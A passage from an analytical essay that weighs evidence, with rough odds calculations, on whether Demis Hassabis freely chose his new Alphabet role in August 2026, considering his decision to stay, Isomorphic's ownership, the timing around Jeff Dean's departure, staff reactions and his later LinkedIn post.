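Hassabis's actions are somewhat better evidence than the memos, because he could realistically have left and gave something up by staying. Investors would surely have backed a new company led by a Nobel laureate with his record, and Dean and his colleagues raised $1.2 billion for theirs within months. An executive who feels humiliated and has offers like that will often take one. If nine in ten executives in his position would stay after a change they chose, and five in ten after one forced on them, his staying multiplies the odds that he chose freely by 1.8, compared with 1.09 for the friendly memo.

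The real figure is lower because of Isomorphic. Alphabet is one of its owners, so Hassabis could not simply take the company with him if he left, and he might lose it shortly before its first human trials. He could therefore have stayed even if he resented the August change. If seven in ten people in his position would stay after a forced change, the multiplier falls to about 1.3.

Staying suggests that Hassabis preferred his new posts to leaving Alphabet, which is consistent with both accounts. It doesn't show whether he preferred them to his old job, which is the question at issue.

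The newsletter Pathfounders, which spread the rumour that he had wanted to leave with Dean, predicted that he would be gone within a year, according to SynBioBeta. If he left before August 2027 to start his own laboratory, that would suggest the new role had not given him what he wanted, though he might still have taken it willingly. Leaving to run Isomorphic as an independent company would fit quite well with his having chosen the role freely.

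### The delay and the surprised staff

The main objection to the view that Hassabis chose the role freely is the timing, since few executives would plan to step down while their flagship model was late. Nolan also reported that staff in London were shocked when Pichai and Hassabis told them the news at the end of the working day. If Hassabis had spent a year planning to step back, he might have prepared them.

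The surprise is easy to explain even if Hassabis chose the role. Alphabet is a listed company, and news about its AI leaders can move its share price, so it had good reason to keep the plan secret whoever had proposed it. Kavukcuoglu already supervised the models and knew the teams, which made a long public handover less necessary than usual. Rumours about power moving to California had circulated for months, so employees had some warning of a change, though not of this one.

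Hassabis's own explanation, that AGI is close, only partly explains the delay. It helps explain why he moved in 2026 rather than 2025, since he was bringing his public forecasts forward in 2026, but not why he moved in August. He told staff that he was excited by Gemini 4's progress, and if he had waited eight weeks, he could have handed over as Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's best model.

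Dean's departure may explain the timing. If Google knew that Dean was about to leave, it had to choose between one day of bad news and two, and a second announcement in October would have revived questions about who was running its AI. On this explanation, Hassabis had already agreed to step back, and Dean's plans determined the date. This fits Dean's remark that his company had come together only in recent weeks. But a Google spokesperson in effect denied it by calling the timing a coincidence, so anyone who uses this explanation to argue that Hassabis chose freely has to doubt one official statement in order to support another.

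Hassabis may also have cared less about appearances than most executives do. He thinks AGI will arrive within a few years and wanted a US testing body in place by the end of 2026, so he may have been unwilling to wait two months for better headlines. This is plausible for Hassabis, but the same could be said of anyone who left at a bad moment.

### What he has said since August

Hassabis has said very little beyond his memo. Three days after the announcement, he posted a message on LinkedIn that SynBioBeta described as a farewell of sorts. He repeated that he had worked towards AGI all his life, believed it was close, and wanted it to benefit everyone. He said the new role would let him concentrate on long-term AGI strategy and scientific breakthroughs.

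Several phrases in the post are almost the same as in the memo, so the two are better treated as one statement than as two independent ones. The post's mention of scientific breakthroughs differs slightly from the memo, which tied his scientific work to Isomorphic, but Hassabis did not explain what else he had in mind. He does not appear to have said publicly when he first thought of stepping back, whether he or Pichai raised the idea, or whether he could have stayed.
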